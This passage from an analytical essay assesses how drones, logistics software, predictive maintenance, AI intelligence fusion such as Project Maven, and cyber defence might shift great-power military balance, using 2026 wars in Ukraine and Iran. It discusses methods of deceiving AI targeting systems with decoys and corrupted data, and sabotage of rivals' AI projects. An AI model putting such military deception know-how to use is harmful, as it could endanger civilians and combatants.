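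Deliveries have lagged behind orders, however. In late August the programme's own tracking site listed 22,320 FPVs on order and 13,440 delivered, although the contracts' deadline of four and a half months had already passed. In *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, Roblin (2026) blames a shortage of non-Chinese motors, batteries, chips, sensors and speed controllers, which are needed because American law bars the military from using Chinese ones. Russia and Ukraine both build millions of small drones from cheap Chinese parts.

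China publishes neither its military drone output nor a separate drone budget, so any comparison with the other three must rely on indirect signs. The clearest is the presence of Chinese parts in other countries' drones. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, a September 2026 study of recovered wreckage and intelligence reports, finds Chinese jet engines, navigation antennas, radio modems and cameras in Russian drones. China also showed its own copy of the Shahed, the Feilong-300D, in 2024. Since China supplies both sides of the largest drone war in history, it could presumably equip its own forces on a similar scale, but whether it has done so is unknown.

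AI does little to relieve these shortages. Software can schedule machines and inspect parts, but it cannot replace a missing motor. Onboard autonomy makes the problem slightly worse, because a drone that guides itself needs a better camera and processor, and American manufacturers are short of both.

### Remote pilots, self-guiding drones and swarms

Most drones over the front line still have a pilot who watches the video and steers by radio until impact. The pilot can tell a tank from a wreck and change targets in flight, but loses the drone if a jammer drowns out the signal. Jamming works best in the last few hundred metres, where the drone is close to the enemy's transmitters and often too low for a clear radio path to its operator. For this reason, both armies also fly drones controlled through a thin optical fibre that trails behind them. Nobody can jam the fibre, but it limits range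 and can snag.

With last-stretch guidance, a drone's pilot only has to choose the target. An onboard program then tracks the target's shape from frame to frame and steers to keep it in the centre of the picture, even if the radio link fails. General Dan Caine, the top US officer, said in September that some first-person-view (FPV) drones in Ukraine now use computer vision to keep heading for their targets without a radio link or satellite navigation (Harper, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*, 2026).

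Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote the CSIS study of the Geran, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raises the share of small drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the middle of those ranges, each drone becomes five times as effective, and by the square law an opponent would need about 2.2 times as many drones to compensate. But the estimate does not come from a controlled trial, and crews probably use the better drones on clearer targets. Smoke, camouflage and decoys can also defeat a program that recognises shapes. Caine spoke of only some drones, so the gain does not yet apply to the millions that Ukraine makes.

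In a true swarm, the drones exchange information and divide the work among themselves. If one is lost, another takes over its target without an order from a person. The United States released 103 small Perdix drones together in a 2016 test. Swarms used in combat have been much smaller. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used coordinating software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with three drones. Britain has since signed an agreement with Ukraine to use battlefield data to develop AI swarms, as Powers notes, which suggests that larger swarms are still in development.

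A night attack by several hundred Gerans is not a swarm, although reports often describe any large attack as one. Since 2025, many Gerans have carried a radio modem that relays signals to other drones nearby. According to CSIS, a message can travel along this chain and take another path if one drone is shot down, so operators in Russia can watch live video and redirect a drone deep inside Ukraine. The network makes the link more robust, but people still steer the drones.

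Swarms would matter most because they would reduce the number of pilots an army needs. Ten million drones a year is about 27,000 a day. If each needed 20 minutes of a pilot's attention, a hypothetical figure, an army would need about 9,000 pilot-hours a day. If one person supervised five drones at once, it would need about 1,800. An army that already had more drones than its pilots could fly could then use its whole stock, which would affect the battle much as a sudden rise in production would.

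### Jamming, interceptors and cheap air defence

Russia has changed the Geran's navigation several times in response to Ukrainian jamming. A drone that relies on satellite signals goes off course when stronger false signals or noise drown them out. Russia added an antenna with several elements, which compares the signals arriving at each element and cancels those that come from a jammer's direction. An antenna with four elements can cancel three sources, and one with eight can cancel seven. In 2024 an eight-element Russian design seems to have had a flaw. According to CSIS, Ukraine's monthly interception rate rose from 77% in February to 97% in May. By the end of 2025 Gerans were flying with 16-element antennas, but a Ukrainian air force official claimed in early 2026 that jamming could still stop nearly half the drones in some night attacks.

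Interceptor drones changed the contest again in spring 2026. These small, fast aircraft ram a Geran or explode beside it, and some cost less than $2,000. Reed's *Iran's Shahed-136 One-Way Attack Drone* (2026), a brief for a group that campaigns for missile defence, estimates that a Shahed costs between $20,000 and $50,000. Even if it took five $2,000 interceptors to destroy one, the defender would spend less than the attacker. With older defences, the defender often spent more, because a missile can cost up to several million dollars. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) found that Russian launches fell noticeably after May, by which time interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones.

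Russia responded with jet-powered drones. It launched about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the gap between launches and interceptions widened. The new models fly at 400 to 500 kilometres an hour, too fast for many of the interceptors and for crews with machine guns. Harasym and colleagues write that Ukraine's leaders had failed to anticipate the change.

Ukraine's drone interception rate has since recovered much of its earlier decline. The table takes its September figures from Zelensky, its late November figures from h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026), and its December figures from Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, as Fenbert reported in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (2026).

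| Period in 2026 | Type of Russian drone | Share stopped | Getting through, per 100 launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Jet-powered | 55% | 45 |
| 22–28 November | Jet-powered | 77% | 23 |
| Early December | Jet-powered | At least 80% | 20 or fewer |
| 22–28 November | Propeller-driven, including decoys | 91% | 9 |
| Early December | Propeller-driven | 95–100% | 0–5 |

When the interception rate is high, small changes in it have a large effect on how many drones an attacker must launch. To get ten drones past a defence that stops 95%, Russia must launch 200. Jet-powered drones reduced that number to about 22 in September, but by December the defence had raised it to 50. Judging the jet engine by its September results would therefore have overestimated its lasting value by more than a factor of two.

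All these rates come from the defender, and decoys inflate them. Suppose Russia launches 60 armed drones and 40 decoys, and Ukraine stops all the decoys and 50 of the armed drones. The overall interception rate is 90%, but the rate against armed drones is 83%. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) puts decoys in the same category as propeller-driven attack drones, so readers cannot correct its figures for decoys. It also gives no launch totals.

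Drones that get past air defenses may still miss their targets. The Institute for Science and International Security's *May 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025) counted 999 hits from 7,974 drones in spring 2025, or 12.5%. CSIS's *Russia’s Intense Air Campaign in October* put the hit rate at 15 to 20% in autumn 2025, while its earlier *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* put it at under 10%. The studies may define a hit differently, so the apparent rise is uncertain. Owl Insight counted 6,421 drones launched and 5,284 stopped in November 2026, so at most 18% could have hit anything.

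Russian claims are even harder to use because, without a count of launches, no interception rate can be calculated. Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026) adds up defence ministry reports of more than 122,000 Ukrainian drones destroyed since January, including 18,200 in August. The August figure averages 587 a day, at a time when Ukraine was building about 300 long-range drones a day. Ukraine may also have used stocks, decoys and shorter-range models near the border, or Russia may have exaggerated.

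There are no comparable combat figures for the United States or China. American results come mostly from trials. All 11 models tested at long distance in the second Drone Dominance competition flew 15 kilometres, whereas only 24% of those in the first managed ten. That is a rapid improvement, but the drones were not under enemy fire.

Jet-powered drones force Ukraine to turn from cheap interceptors, which it can mass-produce, to weapons it cannot. American-made F-16 fighters account for 40% of the jet-powered drones that Ukraine shoots down, and Drapatyi told reporters that the air force has trouble obtaining missiles for the fighters. The Pentagon has also favoured defence in the drones and related systems it sent to its Middle East command this year. The deliveries, worth about $782 million, included more than 24,000 counter-drone systems and about 1,300 long-range attack drones, according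 to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026).

### Moving supplies and predicting demand

Drones are light cargo. A Shahed weighs about 200 kilograms, so all the drones Russia launched in November weighed less than 1,300 tonnes, or about 43 tonnes a day. A few trucks could carry that weight, though the wings make the drones bulky. One Geran that Ukraine shot down in October 2025 contained a part that workers had installed only a week before. Better logistics software would therefore add little to the Geran campaign. It would be more useful to an army that must move fuel, shells, food and spare parts for hundreds of thousands of soldiers.

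Route and load planning means deciding which vehicle carries what, by which road and in what order. The number of possibilities grows very quickly with the number of stops. A truck with ten stops can visit them in more than 3.6 million orders. Vehicles also have limits on weight and volume, some bridges cannot carry the heaviest ones, and ammunition may have to arrive before the guns can move. Software builds a workable plan, improves it by swapping loads or stops, and checks it against these limits, without examining every possible plan.

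The best-known early example is the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which the US military introduced during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91. Planners gave it a list of units and cargo, with origins, destinations and deadlines. It assigned them to ships and aircraft, showed where the plan would fail, and let planners change an assumption and run it again. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence* that DART handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at a time and produced in hours plans that had taken weeks. The research agency DARPA, which had paid for much of the work, said that DART alone repaid its 30 years of investment in AI.

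That statement came from the sponsor and concerned money and planning time. It does not show that the army arrived in the Gulf weeks earlier, because ships still took as long to cross the ocean. Faster planning also did not solve the confusion on arrival. The United States shipped roughly 40,000 containers to the Gulf, and workers had to open more than half to find out what was inside. DART is a good example of a gain in one step that exposed a bottleneck in the next. The coalition's victory over a much weaker opponent is little evidence of DART's value against an equal.

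Demand forecasting addresses a different problem, which is how much to send before anyone asks for it. A common rule is that a unit should reorder when its stock falls to

reorder level = average daily use × delivery time + safety stock

The safety stock protects against days of unusually heavy use. If daily use varies independently around its average, the stock needed for a 95% chance of not running out before a delivery arrives is about 1.64 × the typical daily variation × the square root of the delivery time in days. A hypothetical unit that uses 100 drones a day, with a typical variation of 40, and waits nine days for a delivery must reorder when its stock falls to about 1,097 drones, of which 900 cover expected use and 197 are safety stock. Halving the uncertainty through better forecasting lowers the reorder level by 9%, to 999. Shortening the delivery time to four days lowers it to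 about 532 with no improvement in forecasting.

Faster transport therefore helps this unit several times more than a better forecast would. Forecasting is more valuable for expensive spare parts that units need rarely and unpredictably, because safety stock makes up most of the total. Forecasts from a program trained on past consumption also become less reliable in war. Planners relying on a forecast based on Ukraine's use of interceptors in May would have ordered thousands of the wrong kind for July, when the jet-powered drones arrived.

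### Keeping equipment serviceable

Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings, such as vibration, temperature and metal particles in oil, to estimate when a part will fail, so crews can have a spare ready and replace the part before it breaks. Otherwise they wait for a breakdown or replace parts on a fixed schedule, which discards many that still work. Predictive maintenance could matter a great deal for reusable drones, launch vehicles, radars and the fighters that shoot drones down, but it matters little for a drone that flies once, apart from checks on batteries and stored explosives.

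Suppose a force owns 1,000 reusable systems and can use 60% of them on a given day. If better upkeep raises that share to 75%, the number available rises from 600 to 750, a factor of 1.25. Under the square law, its fighting strength rises by a factor of 1.25², or about 1.56. Against an opponent that was previously its equal, the force would now win while losing 40% of its available systems. The better upkeep would have the same effect as adding 250 systems at the old level of readiness, but a rival counting aircraft in satellite pictures would see no change.

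How hard is it to get from 60% to 75%? The share of time a system is usable is roughly

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time)

A system that works for 30 days and is then out of service for 20 is available 60% of the time. To reach 75%, the force could halve the time out of service to ten days or double the working period to 60. Predicting failures helps with both, because crews can prevent some of them and order parts early for others. But if crews spend most of the 20 days waiting for a part that nobody has made yet, an early warning only lets them join the queue sooner.

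Audits of the American armed forces give little reason to expect a jump of that size. In December 2022 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the services had made limited progress with predictive maintenance, many years after Pentagon policy directed them to adopt it. Some units could describe failures they had prevented, but the services did not consistently measure results, and nobody could say how much the practice had raised readiness overall.

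The designers of the F-35 fighter planned an elaborate information system to track each aircraft's condition and order its parts. In 2023 the GAO found that only about 55% of the American fleet could fly at least one of its missions, far below the military's goals. More than 10,000 components were waiting for repair, and the repair depots were years behind schedule. More data could not make up for missing workshops and technicians. These audits are three and four years old and current AI is much more capable, but aircraft would still wait for parts unless the services have also expanded the depots.

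Readiness gains also tend to shrink just before a war. An air force that plans an attack can postpone training, concentrate its spare parts and bring more aircraft into service for a few weeks. If an air force without predictive maintenance could surge from 60% to 75% for the opening battle, it would erase a rival's peacetime lead of 15 points. Predictive maintenance would then help mainly against a rival taken by surprise, or later in the war, when a side had used up its spare parts and could no longer keep its machines running.

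### Supply under attack

Besides waiting for supplies to run short, an enemy will attack them. Ukraine has aimed its long-range drones mainly at Russian oil and gas, and strikes in November affected about 60% of Russia's refining capacity, according to Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026). "Affected" covers anything from a small fire to a long shutdown, so Russia probably lost much less than that share of its fuel output. Still, the campaign shows that cheap drones can hit the refineries an army depends on, hundreds of kilometres from the front.

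Factories have proved harder to stop. Ukraine attacked the main Geran plant at Alabuga, in the Russian region of Tatarstan, in April 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security found no damage to the production buildings and no fall in launches afterwards. Russia had installed air defences around the site and has since added more assembly halls. A second factory at Izhevsk builds similar drones, which gives Russia some protection against losing either plant.

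The threat of attack changes which transport plan is best. Suppose a convoy can deliver ten loads a day by a fast road or eight by a slow one, and the enemy can ambush one road each day and destroy everything on it. Software that always picks the fast road will deliver nothing once the enemy notices. The best policy is to choose at random each day, with a 4/9 chance of taking the fast road and a 5/9 chance of taking the slow one. This delivers an average of about 4.4 loads a day, whichever road the enemy ambushes. A program designed for peacetime freight would make the convoy predictable, and the better it was at finding the fastest route, the easier its choices would be to guess.

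AI can help replan supply deliveries after attacks. DART's successors can work out within minutes how to divert cargo from a damaged port if they have accurate reports of what remains. Jamming and cyberattacks threaten those reports, and a plan based on outdated information may send trucks to a destroyed bridge. Commanders therefore keep extra stocks, spare vehicles and alternative routes, even though software designed for peacetime efficiency would treat them as waste.

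Munitions stocks are a particular weakness for the United States. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* concludes that operations in 2026 exposed the "insufficient depth" of American munitions and persistent limits on industrial capacity. The committee was arguing for a larger budget, but its bill treats the problem as one of production. Its summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists $47.2 billion for additional munitions and faster production. Better distribution can move the available missiles to the right places without increasing their number.

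### How far drones and logistics could shift a great-power balance

In theory, drones and logistics could produce decisive superiority without the other applications. If one of two equal forces gets 50% more systems, its strength is multiplied by 2.25. Raising its readiness from 60% to 75% multiplies its strength by a further 1.56, and guidance that makes each system 50% more effective brings the total to about 5.3, the ratio at which the winner loses only a tenth of its force. None of the three gains is implausible by itself. Russia and Ukraine have both increased their production by more than 50%, and the gains claimed for last-stretch guidance are several times larger than the one assumed here.

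Countermeasures can quickly reduce the total advantage, as the record in Ukraine shows. If the weaker side improves its defences as Ukraine did between September and December, the share of drones getting through falls from 45% to 20%. If the stronger side's effectiveness falls in proportion, the ratio drops from 5.3 to about 2.3, and the stronger side's expected losses rise from 10% to 24%. It would still win, but losses that high might well deter it from starting the war.

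The war in Ukraine is a limited guide in one respect, because both armies have large numbers of drones and each has cancelled much of the other's advantage. A war in which only one side could mass-produce drones would look different. But that would happen only if the other side neglected drones for years despite seeing them used every day, and none of the four countries considered here is doing that. Even the United States, which is furthest behind in numbers, has started buying them.

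Distance would also limit the use of drones in a war between the United States and China. The small drones that dominate the front in Ukraine fly about 15 kilometres, but the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest and most American bases are much further away. Small drones would matter in a landing on Taiwan, for whichever side could bring them ashore and keep them supplied. Attacks on ships, ports and airfields would need larger drones of the Shahed type, with ranges of 1,000 kilometres or more. The 1,300 attack drones that the Pentagon delivered to the Middle East this year would last six days at Russia's November launch rate. With so few drones, an American lead in guidance software would make little difference.

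Control of components could produce a larger shift than any of the software. China makes the motors, batteries and engines that other countries' drone industries depend on. In a long war it could replace its losses while denying parts to its opponents, and under the square law its advantage would grow each month that the gap in numbers widened. The United States is trying to build its own supply chain, but the late deliveries of 2026 show that the work is incomplete. AI would strengthen China's position by increasing the hits from each drone and the working days from each vehicle, but the advantage would depend on factories that rivals can see and have years to match.

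Drones and logistics alone are therefore more likely to decide a campaign close to the stronger side's factories, or a long war in which both sides must keep replacing their losses, than to give one great power general superiority over another. Much of any further advantage they could provide depends on finding the right targets, because a commander with more drones and faster supply lines still has to locate the enemy.

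## Intelligence fusion and faster targeting

Modern armies collect far more information about an enemy than their analysts can examine. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one person would need 85 years to look through a day of its imagery. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* uses that estimate to explain the appeal of intelligence fusion, in which software combines reports from many sensors into one picture of the battlefield. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's fusion programme, Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

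### How a fusion system works

A satellite might photograph a truck-mounted conventional missile launcher parked among ordinary lorries, while a radar satellite detects it through cloud, a drone films it and a listening post picks up its radio signals. These feeds arrive at different times and in different formats, so the software first places them on a single map and timeline. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 sources into its version of Maven.

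A computer-vision program then searches the images for shapes that resemble a launcher and scores each candidate. Maven displays a yellow box around each likely target. Lowering the score needed for a box marks more launchers, but also more lorries.

The system must also match reports that describe the same object. It compares the reported positions, allowing for each sensor's error and how far a vehicle could have driven between sightings, and checks whether the descriptions agree. Matching errors can make one launcher appear on the map as three, or attribute a launcher's radio signal to a bus.

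Good matching reduces false alarms because different sensors make different mistakes. In a hypothetical area with 100 launchers and 9,900 lorries, a camera program that recognises 90% of launchers and wrongly flags 5% of lorries would flag 90 launchers and 495 lorries. Only 15% of its flags would be right. If the system keeps only the flags confirmed by a radar program with the same error rates, and the two programs' errors are unrelated, 81 launchers and about 25 lorries remain. The system misses nine more launchers than the camera program alone, but 77% of its flags are now right.

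Software ranks the confirmed targets by urgency and importance, and a person decides whether to strike. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that American doctrine requires positive identification, an estimate of civilian harm weighed against military necessity, and a legal review. Maven also compares the distance, fuel and time to strike of the aircraft and missiles that could reach the target, and the operator assigns one. After the strike, commanders use the sensors again to check the damage, so that they do not bomb a target that is already destroyed or leave a working launcher behind.

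### Project Maven from 2017 to 2026

Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work set up Project Maven in 2017 to find people and vehicles in drone video that nobody had time to watch. American forces had begun using Maven's detection programs in Iraq, Syria and Somalia by December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. Google supplied technology for the project until 2018, when it withdrew after employee protests and the data-software company Palantir replaced it.

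Maven expanded from detection to intelligence fusion during Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a 90-day cycle in which soldiers tried the software, developers from at least 21 companies revised it, and the soldiers tried it again. The exercises began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. They produced the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that shows the map, detections and strike orders on one screen. The Pentagon's AI chief says in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that the platform has since replaced "six, eight, ten" separate analysis systems.

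The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In March the Pentagon ordered that it become a permanent programme with its own budget line. Officials now worry most about computing power, because they cannot train models on classified data in commercial datacentres.

Since late 2024 Palantir has also offered the military large language models on classified networks, beginning with Anthropic's Claude. In Maven, these models answer analysts' questions, search for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Maven is a narrow application, but part of it runs on general models from frontier developers. A better general model can therefore speed up targeting without a new weapons programme that a rival might notice.

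Because the military depends on AI vendors, a dispute with one can also interrupt intelligence and targeting work. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. By May it had cleared eight AI vendors for its most secret networks instead of one.

### Measured changes in staffing and speed

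Probasco found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the Scarlet Dragon exercises matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that directed urgent strikes in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The head of the agency that analyses satellite imagery for the US military said the smaller team had outperformed the larger one (Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). But practice targets do not shoot back or try to deceive anyone, and the count of 20 excludes staff at the companies that kept the software working.

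Whitworth also reported that one unit's time from sensing a target to engaging it had fallen from hours to minutes in an exercise. The one comparable figure from combat comes from the war against Iran. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that the head of Air Force special operations credited AI with cutting the time needed to warn aircrews of threats from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

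Some of the gain in speed predates modern AI. In 2007 the National Security Agency deployed a system in Iraq that combined intercepted signals with satellite images, material from raids and reports from the ground. Processing the data in Iraq cut the time needed to get information to troops from days and weeks to hours or minutes. *From Data to Victory* (Goldman and Grossman, 2026) uses this history to argue that a good enough model in a working system is worth more than the most advanced model. If this is right, a rival could gain much of the speed without matching the best American models.

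The main evidence that the language models sped up targeting is an unnamed official's estimate, reported in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The official said they made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but no published test supports the estimate.

### The air campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Al-Monitor (2026) cites an estimate that the pace settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. The White House count included more than 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

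Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, told GZERO Media (2026) that Project Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. These figures are for targets processed, not targets hit. At the higher rate, Maven could have processed all the campaign's targets in less than three days, but the strikes took more than five weeks. Their pace must have depended mainly on something else, such as aircraft, munitions or the supply of targets worth hitting.

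Two comparisons with earlier wars differ widely on the size of the gain. CSIS calls the first day's 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but Kane and Chaudhry put the tempo at a little more than twice that of the opening phase of the 2003 Iraq war. If Kane and Chaudhry are right, American forces could already strike several hundred targets a day without Maven, so the tenfold figure cannot describe their total firepower. Even the doubling reflects two decades of other improvements in aircraft and weapons.

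In July the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, recalls similar remarks by American leaders in Korea and Afghanistan. Faster processing is of little use to a commander who has already struck most known targets. It could help find mobile forces that appear later, but only if sensors detect them.

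### Accuracy and hurried approval

Throughput is the number of targets a system handles, and accuracy is the share of them it identifies correctly. In 2024 evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software has changed a lot since then, but Kane and Chaudhry found that nobody can say how many of its identifications in Iran were correct.

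When weapons are limited, a faster but less accurate targeting system can reduce the number of real targets an army hits. If a force can strike 500 targets a day and chooses them with 84% accuracy, it hits 420 real ones. If it instead picks 500 at random from a list of 5,000 that software generated with 60% accuracy, it hits about 300. In practice, people check the software's labels, which raises the accuracy but uses up some of the time the software saved.

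Army leaders want units to make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour. If a cell of 20 people shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough time to confirm a tank in the desert, but probably not to find out who uses a building. In Gaza, Israeli reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person flagged by a system called Lavender, which officers thought was wrong 10% of the time. The Israeli military disputes parts of that account. With so little time, a reviewer can catch an obvious mistake, but not one that takes a second source to detect.

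The worst known error of the Iran campaign was an American strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day, which killed at least 156 people, including 120 children. The building had once been part of a military complex. Some reports attribute the strike to overreliance on AI, but Kane and Chaudhry think the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases. Either way, faster processing did not correct the old record, and the weapon hit a building of no military value.

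A system can also detect an object correctly and still misjudge it. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven spotted a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the three men inside died. A survivor said all three were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected the claim. Errors can kill friendly forces too. In 2003, largely automatic Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three aircrew.

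### Targets destroyed and aims achieved

Cooper said that the campaign met its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power. But O'Connor reported that in late November, almost nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and had effectively blockaded the Strait of Hormuz. Both accounts can be true, because an enemy can lose much of its strength and still have enough to close a narrow waterway.

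Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. A government cannot use targeting software to work out which losses would make its enemy give in. The campaign has not given the United States decisive superiority even over Iran, which is far weaker than China or Russia.

### Why fusion might multiply everything else

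The case for fusion as a multiplier is that every weapon depends on good targeting. If drones deliver a quarter of a force's strikes, making them 20% more effective would improve the force's total strike effectiveness by 5%. Raising the share of all strikes aimed at real targets from 60% to 72% would improve it by 20%, because the gain also applies to every missile, bomb and shell. Fusion also makes range more useful, since most of a missile's 1,000-kilometre range is wasted if its owner can find targets only within 100 kilometres.

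Knowing where the enemy is also helps a commander concentrate forces. Under Lanchester's square law, two equal forces that meet all at once destroy each other. But if one finds the other split in half and fights each half in turn, it destroys both halves and keeps 71% of its own strength, without better weapons or more soldiers.

A speaker at a Palantir event covered by Al-Monitor made a much stronger claim for the technology, that cutting the kill chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. Palantir sells such a system, and both the company and the Pentagon declined to comment on how Maven had performed in Iran.

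Fusion also multiplies mistakes. Moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems was slow, but it gave analysts several chances to notice that a report looked wrong. If every weapon takes its targets from one map, a single false entry can misdirect all of them. Probasco (2026) warns in *The Data Is the Target* that reliance on AI analysis makes corrupting an enemy's data a military strategy in itself.

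### Deception planned by AI

In a January 2026 RAND study, Burdette and colleagues describe "fog of war machines", programs that plan deception as a continuous optimisation problem. These programs could direct swarms of physical and electronic decoys, generate fake radio traffic, move troops while no satellite is overhead, and reveal some real units to make the false ones more believable. According to ScienceBlog's account of the study, successful deceptions in the past often depended on a few talented amateurs, but software could make deception routine.

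Decoys can undo most of what fusion gained in the example of the 100 launchers. If the launchers' owner adds 400 decoys that fool the camera and the radar as often as real launchers do, 324 of them pass both tests. The list then has about 430 flagged objects, of which 81 are launchers, so the share that are real falls from 77% to 19%. An attacker who strikes everything on the list needs more than five weapons for each real launcher, up from 1.3.

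But decoys that fool every sensor are hard to make. If the same 400 decoys fool the camera 90% of the time and the radar only 10%, just 36 fool both, and accuracy stays at 57%. An earlier RAND report concluded that attacks designed to hide objects from AI threaten the US military less than academic research implies, partly because systems can combine several types of sensor. It also found that simpler concealment is often cheaper and more effective, so the hider may do better with nets, tunnels and radio silence than by trying to fool the software.

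The RAND study gives a mathematical reason why fusion cannot always keep up. Suppose a camera and a radar each report 12 vehicles in the same area. There are about 479 million ways to pair the two lists, but known methods find the best pairing quickly. With a third sensor's list, the number of combinations rises to about 230 quadrillion and the problem becomes NP-hard, which means no known method always finds the best answer quickly. Real systems manage because they can rule out most combinations, such as those that match vehicles 50 kilometres apart. A force trying to hide can prevent this by crowding real vehicles and decoys together.

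More computing power would not help with information that no sensor has collected. A launcher that stays silent in a tunnel produces no data to fuse, and no program can read an order the enemy's commander has not yet decided to give. Burdette and colleagues argue that this limit would hold even for a superintelligent system. This is the strongest part of their case because it does not depend on how good AI becomes. Their forecast that the fog of war may thicken is less certain because it rests on reasoning about technology that neither side has yet used on a large scale.

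Armed forces are nonetheless preparing for this contest. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026), a participant recalls making a fake radio call near Pokrovsk in Ukraine because Russian forces were listening. *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the US Army's new concept of operations makes deception a main task for uncrewed vehicles. *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated ‘personalities’ for decoy cellphones* (Peck, 2026) describes a plan for phones that imitate real people well enough to fool enemy AI. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) considers a method that needs no equipment in the field, in which fake pictures of rocket launchers would mislead an opponent about their number and position, though errors such as the wrong number of axles can expose a fake.

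Intelligence fusion can weaken an enemy even when it fails to find the enemy's forces, because hiding makes those forces less effective. A launcher crew that moves only between satellite passes and never uses its radio fires less often and coordinates poorly with other crews. Submarines can similarly keep a fleet occupied without sinking a ship.

### From Iran to a peer

Against Iran, fusion let the United States choose and strike thousands of known or visible targets with far fewer staff than it once needed, and probably made its aircrews safer. Against a peer's airfields, ports and factories, fusion would add little beyond faster planning, because both sides already know where these are. It would add most against mobile launchers, ships and air defences, but a capable opponent would try hardest to hide these.

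*To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that Chinese troops are already learning to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to feed false data into an opponent's systems and to swamp those systems with noise. The troops also practise noticing when their own machines are wrong. This training does not prove they would succeed in war, but it suggests that the US could not count on facing an enemy as exposed as Iran.

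A peer could also attack the sensors. Whitworth said that both China and Russia have deployed electronic warfare systems, directed-energy weapons and missiles that can reach satellites. A fusion system with fewer feeds has fewer independent checks, so a decoy that fools the remaining sensors is more likely to go undetected. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* notes that both countries also use AI in targeting. The American advantage would therefore be only the amount by which its system outperforms its rival's.

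On the other hand, Maven's spare capacity might be more useful in a larger war. China has many more ships, aircraft and launchers than Iran, and its forces would keep moving, so analysts would have to find the same targets repeatedly. Processing 5,000 targets a day could then matter, if the United States had enough long-range weapons to strike them. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, doubts that its supply chains are ready to sustain a pace like the one in Iran for months or years.

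A peer would probably be in the most danger on the first day of a war, when many of its mobile forces might still be at known bases and its decoys in storage. If 1,000 accurate strikes hit them there, the peer would have far fewer forces left to protect through deception. It can reduce that risk by dispersing its forces in a crisis, if it has enough warning and its communications still work.

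## Cyber defence and the loss of a rival's means of sabotage

Drone links, supply plans and targeting maps all run on networks that an enemy will try to enter. An intruder could read the plans, plant false targets or shut a system down. Suppose an army depends on five linked systems, and each has an independent 90% chance of surviving the cyberattacks that open a war. The chance that all five survive is 59%. If better defences raise each system's chance to 98%, the chance that all five survive rises to 90%. Cyber defence therefore makes the gains from every other application of AI more dependable, though it adds no firepower itself.

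Cyber defence also affects deterrence in a way that drones and logistics do not. MAIM works only while rivals can sabotage a frontier project, and most of the methods that *Superintelligence Strategy* favours involve hacking. If AI made networks much harder to enter, a state could lose its ability to sabotage a rival's project because of security work it had never thought worth opposing.

### What AI does for defenders

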